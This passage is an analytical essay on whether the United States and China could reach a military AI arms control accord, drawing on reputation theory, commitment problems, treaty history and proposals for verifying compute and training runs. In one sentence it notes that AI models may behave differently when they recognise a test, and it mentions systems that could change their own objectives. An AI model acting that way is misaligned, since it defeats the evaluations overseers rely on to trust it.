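The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner apply the argument from interests to treaties in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that governments cooperate when their interests coincide, when both need a common rule, when a strong state coerces a weak one, or when two states that deal with each other repeatedly refrain from exploiting each other for fear of retaliation. In their view, a treaty clarifies what the parties expect of each other and what counts as a breach, but does little by itself to make them comply. They conclude that cooperation ends once the interests change, even if the treaty is still formally in force.

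Goldsmith and Posner do give reputation some role in dealings between two states, alongside retaliation, but are more sceptical about treaties with many members. Brewster, another legal scholar, sees the appeal of Guzman's theory, because if reputational costs were strong enough, any state would benefit from complying with a wide range of agreements. Brewster's own work is about the limits of those costs.

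American and Russian arms control offers this view some support. Putin signed the Moscow Treaty before the ABM withdrawal had taken effect. Russia later negotiated New START with the country that had left the ABM Treaty, and extended it in 2021 after the United States also left the INF and Open Skies treaties. Both governments wanted the limits each time. Lost trust may still have affected the terms, since the Moscow Treaty had no verification rules of its own and was easy to leave.

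Interests are especially hard to rely on when both sides can see that the balance of power is about to change. Both gain from a deal now, but one will later gain from breaking it, which is known as the commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used this problem to explain why governments fight when a bargain would leave both better off, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed the idea.

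Suppose A and B compete for influence in a region, and each values all of it at 100 a year. They are equally strong, so an arms race would give each half the influence at a cost of 10, leaving it with 40. An agreement to limit their forces and share influence equally gives each 50, so both are better off signing. But B's economy is growing faster. In ten years, B could expect an arms race to give it influence worth 75, or 65 after the same cost, while the agreement would still give it only 50. B will then want to leave the agreement or renegotiate it to get at least 65.

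B's leaders may intend to keep the agreement when they sign it, but they cannot bind the successors who will have the extra power. A can foresee this, and if it expects to end up with 35 or less, it may prefer to race now, while it is still B's equal, in the hope of preserving its position. B could try to compensate by offering A more than half today, but Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift is so large and fast that nothing B can offer now would be enough.

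An honest record is of limited use to B here, because A is not worried about B's honesty. But A's fear depends on what it thinks a stronger B would do, and past conduct may affect that belief. Lawrence's *The Beholders of Time* combines commitment problems with reputation theory to study how long wars last. It discusses the argument that a war following a power shift becomes especially long and destructive if one side decides that the other is aggressive by nature.

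### The INF Treaty as a defence of withdrawal

The American exit from the INF Treaty is the best example of a revocation that circumstances might excuse. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. It banned both conventional and nuclear ground-launched missiles, with ranges starting at 500 kilometres. Each side could inspect the other's sites until 2001, and after that each relied on its own intelligence.

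American officials first raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly developed the missile. The treaty let governments test missiles intended for ships or aircraft at ranges over 500 kilometres, provided they used a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia tested the 9M729 at ranges well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

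Russia denied this throughout. In January 2019 its officers showed foreign military attachés near Moscow a launcher and a missile canister, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials dismissed the display because seeing a stationary missile does not establish its range. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American interceptor launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

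The two governments took the dispute to the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 without settling it. On 4 December 2018 the NATO allies endorsed the American finding, and the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty in August.

China's missiles were part of the American reasoning for leaving the treaty. China had never joined it and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would break the treaty if China belonged to it. Trump complained about both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place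 new ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

Russia also complained about missiles in countries near its borders, and in October 2007 it and the United States jointly invited other states at the United Nations to give up such weapons, but none did. A defender of the withdrawal can therefore argue that any government in the American position would have left, because its partner was cheating and a rival was free to build what the treaty forbade. If that is true, the exit is no evidence about American reliability, and A's belief in the earlier Bayesian example stays at 0.70.

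### How far the excuse holds

The claim that any government would have left the INF Treaty is too strong. President Obama's administration accused Russia in 2014 of violating it with a new cruise missile, but stayed in the treaty for the rest of its term. Staying was somewhat easier then, because the first reports that Russia had deployed the missile came in early 2017. Several European governments accepted that Russia was in violation but still wanted to save the treaty, although the missile threatened them more directly than it did the United States.

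Some American officials also seem to have wanted to leave the treaty for reasons unrelated to Russian cheating. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued in a newspaper article in 2011, three years before the public accusation against Russia, that the United States should either bring other countries into the treaty or abandon it, because states such as China and Iran were freely building the missiles it banned. If China's missiles were reason enough to leave, the United States might have left even if Russia had complied, and a future partner would find that much harder to overlook than a withdrawal over cheating.

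Governments outside the dispute could not check the American evidence, most of which was secret. Suppose A is unsure about the excuse and gives even odds that it is genuine. Any government would have left if the excuse is genuine, while the earlier revocation rates of 0.2 for reliable governments and 0.6 for unreliable ones apply if it is false. Averaged over the two cases, reliable governments leave with probability 0.6 and unreliable ones with probability 0.8. A's belief that the other government is reliable then falls from 0.70 to about 0.64, just below the trust threshold of 0.67. A would have to be nearly 70 per cent sure that the excuse was genuine to remain willing to sign.

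Later evidence can change that estimate. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. This supports the American account of the missile, but the evidence came six years after the treaty ended and from a government at war with Russia.

Governments behave as though excuses matter. Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that states accused of breaking international rules choose their defences to limit the damage to their reputations. Sweden, which has a strong record on human rights, once offered a legally dubious defence, while Kyrgyzstan, known for weak rule of law, claimed to be acting on principle. The years that Washington and Moscow spent arguing over one missile fit this pattern. Press could reply that leaders often worry about their reputations without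 good reason, as the American and British officials he studied did.

A harder problem for the interests view is that a good excuse for leaving one agreement can also be a reason for caution about the next. If the United States left the INF Treaty because a third country was arming and technology had moved on, a negotiator should ask whether the same could happen again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note a version of this objection to Mercer, that even when observers explain an action by its circumstances, those circumstances may recur. A government that leaves whenever its interests change gives others reason to expect it to do so again. If every government behaves this way, the American record is no worse than any other, but then no government's long-term promises deserve much confidence.

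### From whether reputation matters to when

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also think Press looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. By the time a crisis begins, officials have already used the other side's past conduct to judge its interests. During the crisis they discuss what is new, such as troop movements and the latest diplomatic message, so the archives contain few references to earlier disputes.

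Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from British behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia, that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions rather than fight. Once the invasion had begun, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war for them. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would find a judgement about interests and miss the past conduct behind it. Costa Méndez was wrong, which shows that leaders can rely on a reputation even when it is a poor guide.

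Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found statistical evidence that states face more challenges after backing down, and that this effect is weaker when the new dispute is about a different subject. Their findings fall between Schelling's view and that of the critics.

The two camps have since moved closer together. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) recall a 1965 Defense Department memo that gave America's reputation 70 per cent of the weight in the case for staying in Vietnam. They still defend the importance of reputation, pointing out that states which keep their alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms. The critic they were answering replied in War on the Rocks that the study in question had tested a much narrower idea, that failing to act on one commitment makes a country's next threats ineffective. The critic did not rule out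 that a government's wider record influences how others treat its threats and promises.

Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed several new books in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) and saw an important step towards agreement that reputation matters, as well as more precise accounts of when it matters most. They also complained that scholars had said too little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations and had concentrated on reputations for resolve at the expense of other kinds. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had left open whether a reputation for honesty or reliability spreads as a reputation for resolve does. That is the more important question for arms control, because a government can be willing to fight and still be a poor treaty partner.

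## The view that an accord would bind only one side

A reputation for reliability matters less to people who have already made up their minds about the other government. In both the United States and China, some analysts oppose arms control agreements because they expect only their own side to be held to them. The American analysts cite the difference between the two political systems, and the Chinese analysts cite the difference in power.

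### The American case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They say that the rule of law would make Americans obey an AI treaty, "more or less", while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They believe Chinese leaders favour AI arms control because they know this. China is also behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if a treaty slowed the United States while China sped up. They say China already does the same in trade, accepting the benefits of agreements and using state power to escape the obligations.

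A free press would add to this asymmetry. An American reporter might expose a secret violation by the Pentagon, but a Chinese reporter could hardly publish a story about one by the People's Liberation Army.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary the free-market think tank published shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, makes a case that depends less on Chinese intentions. R Street argues that when compliance is hard to check and cheating carries little risk, whichever side honours an agreement loses to the side that doesn't. In its view, AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. Advocates of verification dispute this.

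In Kydd's model, Dodge and Hochberg put China's probability of keeping an accord close to zero, so almost no terms would justify signing one. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs instead. R Street objects to the payoffs, and its objection would be much weaker if inspectors could catch a cheater early. It also supports talks, crisis channels, voluntary norms and work by the two governments towards a consensus on AI-enabled military systems, provided that nothing enforceable limits American AI development. R Street might therefore accept a modest political accord on military use.

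### The naval treaty that Japan left

R Street's first precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. R Street concedes that the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, but argues that navies began planning for compliance instead of their strategic needs. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, the other members were left with fleets organised around rules their adversary no longer recognised.

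The treaty did less harm than this suggests. Japan had to give two years' notice, which it did in December 1934, and the treaty ended for every member at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a looser successor that allowed them to exceed its limits if an outsider did so, and they used that clause in 1938. American shipbuilding had lagged partly because Congress had not paid for all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, and it did not authorise the navy to build up to the limits until March 1934. In 1940 it voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70 per cent, an expansion that Japan could not match.

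Japan's exit was therefore visible, and its rivals had years to respond. Some of R Street's argument still holds. The 1922 treaty had also stopped the United States from adding fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, and both were still weakly defended when Japan attacked in 1941. Japan also concealed the size of its new battleships, which were nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had permitted. When a government withdraws openly, its rivals know that the limits are over, but they don't learn from the withdrawal what it will build next.

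### The weapons ban that the Soviet Union broke

The second precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is stronger. Governments that signed it promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons. R Street recounts that the Soviet Union began a secret programme immediately after signing and built it into one of the largest in history, while the countries that complied held back. South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes. R Street considers this worse than Japan's exit because the compliant countries "never saw the defection coming".

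The convention, however, did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of violating it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention's failure is therefore poor evidence about agreements with verification measures, such as the INF Treaty or New START, but it does suggest that a military AI accord relying on declarations alone could fail too.

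There were also some visible signs of the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. For more than a decade, the United States could neither prove its strong suspicions nor do much about them. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

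It is also hard to say what the compliant countries lost. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The United States would probably have gone without them whether or not there was a treaty. AI is different because both armed forces want it badly.

Dodge and Hochberg prefer the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German forces after the First World War. The other parties knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it, so better inspections would not have helped. Dodge and Hochberg also describe Soviet compliance with nuclear agreements as extremely poor, but some violations were caught. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet Union eventually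 agreed to dismantle it.

### How firmly American law binds the United States

Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions ruled out cheating "while agreements were in effect". That does not rule out withdrawal, because the president can end an agreement and American courts have declined to intervene. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979. A federal court dismissed a similar suit over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

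The courts have even less power over political commitments. The Iran agreement was one, and Trump withdrew from it while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A military AI accord may well take the same form. It would also cover classified programmes, which are much harder for judges and reporters to examine than a private company's conduct.

Law probably makes secret American violations rarer, which Chinese officials might value, but it gives them little assurance that the accord would outlast the president who signed it. Fears that China will cheat and that the United States will leave may both be justified, and the American record makes it hard to argue that only China is unreliable.

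### The Chinese case

In the Chinese version of the argument, the stronger power writes the rules to preserve its lead and withdraws when they start to work against it. In *China’s Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) describe how Chinese experts' views developed over the previous decade. Many saw American calls for arms control as a trap, designed to lock in nuclear superiority and weaken China's ability to retaliate. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese strategists accepted that American-Russian agreements could reduce the risk of nuclear war, but worried that their success would lead to pressure on China to join.

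They also feared demands for openness, for reasons a Chinese nuclear expert explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. For many years after China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, it had so few that a first strike might have destroyed them all. China therefore relied on "quantitative ambiguity". An attacker that didn't know how many weapons China had could not be confident of destroying every one. Declarations and inspections like those in New START would have removed this protection, while doing little harm to the United States, which had a much larger force.

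To the Chinese, American missile defences made the problem worse. If a first strike destroyed most of China's missiles, a few interceptors might stop the rest. This is why the American exit from the ABM Treaty mattered to China, which had never belonged to it. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu reports a more alarming inference among Chinese scholars, that if the United States will not accept a China with a credible arsenal, it may one day consider a pre-emptive strike or nuclear blackmail.

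Hiim and Trøan found that this scepticism hardened during Trump's first term. Chinese officials called the accusation of Russian cheating on the INF Treaty a pretext and said the United States wanted a free hand to deploy missiles in Europe and Asia. Esper's announcement about missiles in Asia, the day after the treaty ended, could only have strengthened that belief. Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in the Chinese military's newspaper that the withdrawal was "entirely logical", because the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

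In 2020, while trying to bring China into talks, Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to win an arms race and "spend the adversary into oblivion". Tong Zhao, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in *View From Beijing* (2020) that such threats reinforced a long-standing Chinese suspicion that arms control is a concession the strong impose on the weak. The Japan Times (2020) quotes Zhao as saying that China saw the American push for three-way talks as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

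The expert writing for Brookings describes a smaller disappointment that has lasted for decades. China showed American scientists its nuclear test site in the early 1990s, but the United States then went back on its promise to host Chinese scientists in Nevada. Chinese organisers of later exchanges constantly worried that the same thing would happen again.

### The slowdown argument of 2026

The same suspicion appeared in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. He also urged the US government not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang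 objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate in pacing AI while also wanting restrictions to hold it back.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), thought the motive was simply that a country struggling to keep its lead would like its rivals to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own objectives.

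Ma's prediction has not held up well. Faisal reports that two days before the forum Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The reactions are also weak evidence about a military accord, because Amodei was speaking for a company and most of the critics appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that chose whom to quote. The Chinese government also has its own worries about AI. Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security had just published an essay on six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime.

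Ma thinks Americans want a slowdown because they are ahead, while Dodge and Hochberg think China wants one because it is behind. Both could be correct, because they are imagining different outcomes. The leader would stay in front if both countries kept the agreement, but the follower would catch up if only the leader kept it. Each critic assumes the outcome that is worse for their own country. Dodge and Hochberg would instead keep China behind by denying it chips, which would confirm Ma's suspicion.

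### China's own secrecy and buildup

The Chinese argument was most persuasive when China had a small, vulnerable arsenal. In 2021 Hiim and Trøan cited an estimate in the low 200s for Chinese warheads, against about 3,800 American ones. The Pentagon put China's total above 600 by mid-2024. The Brookings expert says that secrecy alone was no longer enough, so China put its weapons on submarines and mobile launchers to make them harder to find. These changes may have protected the arsenal, but they also weaken the original reason for concealing its size.

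In a November 2025 white paper, printed in China Daily, the Chinese government claimed the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-armed state. Its promise never to use nuclear weapons first has stayed the same for decades. But an American planner sees an arsenal that has roughly tripled, and China has not officially said where the growth will stop. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025) describes a Chinese tradition of high secrecy that puts military capability ahead of reassurance and risk reduction. Wu attributes this tradition to China's position as the weaker party and sees new challenges for it as China's forces grow. A country that refuses limits while it catches up is also using arms control to serve its own interests.

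Ling's charge applies more widely than Ling intended. Goldsmith and Posner say much the same of every government, that it cooperates as long as doing so serves its interests. The INF Treaty is also weak evidence that the United States leaves as soon as a rule harms its interests, because the United States stayed in the treaty for more than thirty years, even as China built the kinds of missiles that the treaty banned.

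Some Chinese specialists think agreements could serve China well. Zhao (2020) argued in *Arms Control Today* that arms control could help China prevent future threats to its security. In *View From Beijing*, Zhao suggested that China and the United States study whether American defences could be made to work against North Korean missiles without threatening China's ability to retaliate. China would then get something concrete in exchange for its own restraint.

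### When breaking an accord pays

Both cases against signing assume that the other side would gain by breaking the accord, and that the breach would go unseen or unanswered. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let G be what a government gains if it breaks an accord and gets away with it, L what it loses if its partner sees the breach and responds, and q the probability that the partner does both. Breaking the accord pays when

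(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, breaking the accord benefits a government only when q is below 0.25. A partner that detected half of all breaches and responded to half of those would put q at exactly 0.25. Better detection is of no use if the partner never responds, as happened with the Treaty of Versailles. A partner that is willing to respond can still do little without proof, which the United States lacked for years over Soviet biological weapons.

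A government that catches its partner cheating can suspend its own compliance or leave, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, so the accord binds only one side for as long as the breach stays hidden. But if a hidden AI programme produced a decisive advantage within months, the other side's response might come too late.

The gain from breaking an accord also depends on what it forbids. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* proposes that the two leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, and that their governments explore promises not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems and a ban on unmanned craft carrying nuclear weapons. Neither government has much to gain by letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, so even a poorly verified promise might hold. A promise not to attack the other side's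 command systems would be harder to keep, because such an attack could be tempting in a war. A limit on autonomous drones near Taiwan would be even harder to keep, because both armed forces expect such weapons to matter there and a change in software might be enough to break the rule.

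## The view that verification and design can take the place of trust

Critics in the United States and China fear a hidden breach most, so an agreement that exposed cheating early would address much of their objection. In 2026 several writers argued that the two countries could reach such an agreement without trusting each other. Most were writing about the general dangers of advanced AI, such as loss of control, and said little about armed forces.

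### Proposals for cooperation without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the first workable pact should be "designed for a world without trust". Wagman points out that a country has strong reason to stop complying if it suspects that the other's developers are secretly continuing the work. Wagman therefore proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development each would then slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants only to make cheating detectable, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice.

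Wagman (2026) asked governments to bring in experts who know how to turn a shared risk into binding commitments between parties that distrust each other. Wagman's own experience comes partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global rules against money laundering. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another's controls, and it publicly lists countries whose controls are weak, which makes foreign banks warier of them. But that pressure has mostly fallen on smaller economies, and it is hard to see who could apply it to the United States or China.

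In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with narrow measures to prevent extreme risks and manage crises, along with investment in verification tools. Experts from the two countries could compare their general approaches to testing AI models without sharing sensitive details. Singer expects each small agreement to build some of the trust that a larger one would need. The laboratory results of Yoder and Haynes suggest a limit to this, because players learned little about their partners from cooperation at very low stakes.

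Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China supports this view. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that "the order is wrong" in the advice, often given, to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards. During the Cold War, satellites, seismic monitors and inspections meant that neither superpower had to rely only on the other's good intentions. A comparison of past agreements in War on the Rocks offers Dong some support, concluding that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

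For AI, Dong proposes safety tests that independent parties can repeat, and records of what a model did that would show any tampering. Cryptography could prove some facts about a model without revealing its data or inner workings. Dong admits that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong also suspects that American safety standards protect American companies, and so wants the two countries to design the checks together.

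These proposals would have to be extended to cover a military AI accord. Wagman lists military use among the subjects the two governments are unlikely to agree on soon.

### How early detection lowers the trust threshold

The earlier example of governments A and B shows why verification might work even after trust has fallen. A needed to be about 67 per cent sure that B would keep the accord before signing, but B's revocation of an earlier agreement had reduced A's confidence to 44 per cent. The threshold was high because A's payoff S, for keeping an accord that B breaks, was 0.

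Suppose that monitoring would now reveal a breach within weeks, so that A could respond before falling far behind. A would still do slightly worse than if neither side had complied, which is worth 2, but S would rise from 0 to 1.5. The threshold becomes

(2 − 1.5) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1.5)) = 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33.

A's confidence of 0.44 is now high enough, and A should sign even though it trusts B no more than before.

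The monitoring could be somewhat worse and still be enough. The threshold falls to 0.44 once S reaches about 1.2, which is when early detection spares A roughly three-fifths of its loss. If A were only 10 per cent sure of B, S would have to be about 1.9, so early detection would have to spare A almost all of its loss.

The calculation still assumes that A prefers mutual restraint to an advantage over B. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A government that expected to win the race outright would disagree, even with better monitoring of its rival.

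### Why governments resist inspections

If verification can do so much, governments should have limited their weapons far more often than they have. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why they haven't. A government can always prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access. In the paper's model, if inspections had no side effects, two rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Each would detect the other's cheating at once and so be no worse off than without the agreement, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race.

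An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn where its defences are weak. Monitoring must reveal enough for one state to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the first would do better to use the information to attack or outbuild the other. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Suppose that state A needs at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach to deter state B from cheating, but B can safely allow only enough access to give A a 40 per cent chance. No inspection arrangement will then satisfy both. An agreement becomes possible if new equipment gives A a 60 per cent chance with the access B can safely allow, or if A can learn enough from satellites and spies to do without inspectors.

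Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers could count one another's battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. They agreed on naval limits but not on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its military stocks were.

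In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, its leaders believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow them, and American intelligence reportedly did penetrate the inspection body. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the American invasion in 2003. A neutral inspectorate can avoid the trade-off only if both sides believe it is neutral and will keep what it learns secret.

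The INF Treaty is a more hopeful case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, American negotiators devised a narrower arrangement for a Soviet missile factory, in which a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

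The theory predicts that a secretive state will find inspections especially hard to accept, because its military sites hold many other secrets. China fits that description, and its long reliance on ambiguity about the size of its arsenal illustrates the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States would also have secrets to protect, including those of the companies that build its most capable AI.

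### Technology with both military and civilian uses

In later work with Tristan Volpe, Jane Vaynman studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they ask how those uses differ. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws partly on their work in its discussion of AI.

They first consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, which they call distinguishability. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are harder to tell apart.

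They then consider how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which they call integration. Nuclear plants do little except produce energy or bomb material, so inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why many states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. When a technology is widely used, an inspector sent to check one use may learn about dozens of others.

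Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and peaceful uses cannot be told apart and the technology is widespread. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and armed forces and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried several times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. Political relations were also poor for part of this period, but American officials repeatedly named verification as the obstacle.

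AI seems to have the same two problems. Much the same software can plan deliveries for a retailer or an army, and businesses and armed forces are both adopting it quickly. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that governments try to regulate how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. The disadvantage is that a victim can respond to misuse only after it has happened.

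### Counting silos and checking for human approval

Missile silos are close to ideal for verification because they are large, take many months to build and cannot be moved. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 200 new silos in the deserts of northern and western China, without inspectors or China's permission. The images could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles.

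A rule that a person must approve every strike would be hard to verify. Approval may take a few seconds in a secret command post, and the equipment looks the same from outside whether or not the software waits for it. A log could record that an officer confirmed a target at a certain time, but not whether the officer had enough time and information to make a real decision. The log would also reveal targets and tactics, so no armed force would readily hand it to a rival.

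Other parts of a military AI programme fall between these extremes.

| Evidence | What another government could observe | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Their number and location, by satellite | Whether each holds a missile, and how many warheads the missile carries |
| AI chips and data centres | Large buildings, power supplies and chip sales | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
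| Training runs | The amount of computing involved, if there is agreed monitoring | How the armed forces will use the finished model |
| Military doctrine | Published rules on human control | Secret orders, and what commanders would do in a war |
| Exercises | How crews and machines behave, if observers may attend | How they would behave under attack |
| Logs of military decisions | Whether an operator confirmed an action, if the owner shares them | Whether the operator used any judgement |

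Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on chips, data centres and training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence that could support one another. Chips could have built-in security features that record what they do, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three sources, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but much of the equipment does not yet exist or needs more testing.

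Some gaps in verification may have solutions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready. But inspections would require more access, which is what governments are most reluctant to give. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips when neither side trusts the other's hardware.

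All of this would help with a limit on training very large models, but much less with a rule on human approval. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, which puts many weapons outside the reach of their methods. Even perfect knowledge of how a government trained a model would not show what its officers allow the model to do.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at an American national laboratory, argue that limits on military AI are hard to verify because there is nothing physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against an agreed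 standard. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable test can establish whether an AI model in a command system would start or worsen a conflict.

They suggest researching whether limits on computing power would be more useful if applied only to military AI, where they suspect more computing power is more closely tied to particular dangers. This is still a hypothesis, and governments would first need a way to tell military computing from civilian computing.

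### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that solving one of these problems can worsen another. Daley imagines an accord under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, and let the other side monitor it. The accord would only protect both countries from surprise, without limiting what either may build.

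Under this accord, AI companies and data centres would keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. To judge whether a run had stayed below the threshold, the monitors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The same information would show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites worked for the military.

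Each government would therefore restrict the data it handed over, leaving the other less certain of its compliance. Better AI analysis could reduce that uncertainty by extracting more from the same data, but it would also reveal more secrets, including from data collected years earlier. The monitored government would then want to share even less. Domestic opponents of the accord could cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would be more intrusive and increase the fear of spying.

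In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators also considered inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to tolerate, rather than a scientific finding. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests.

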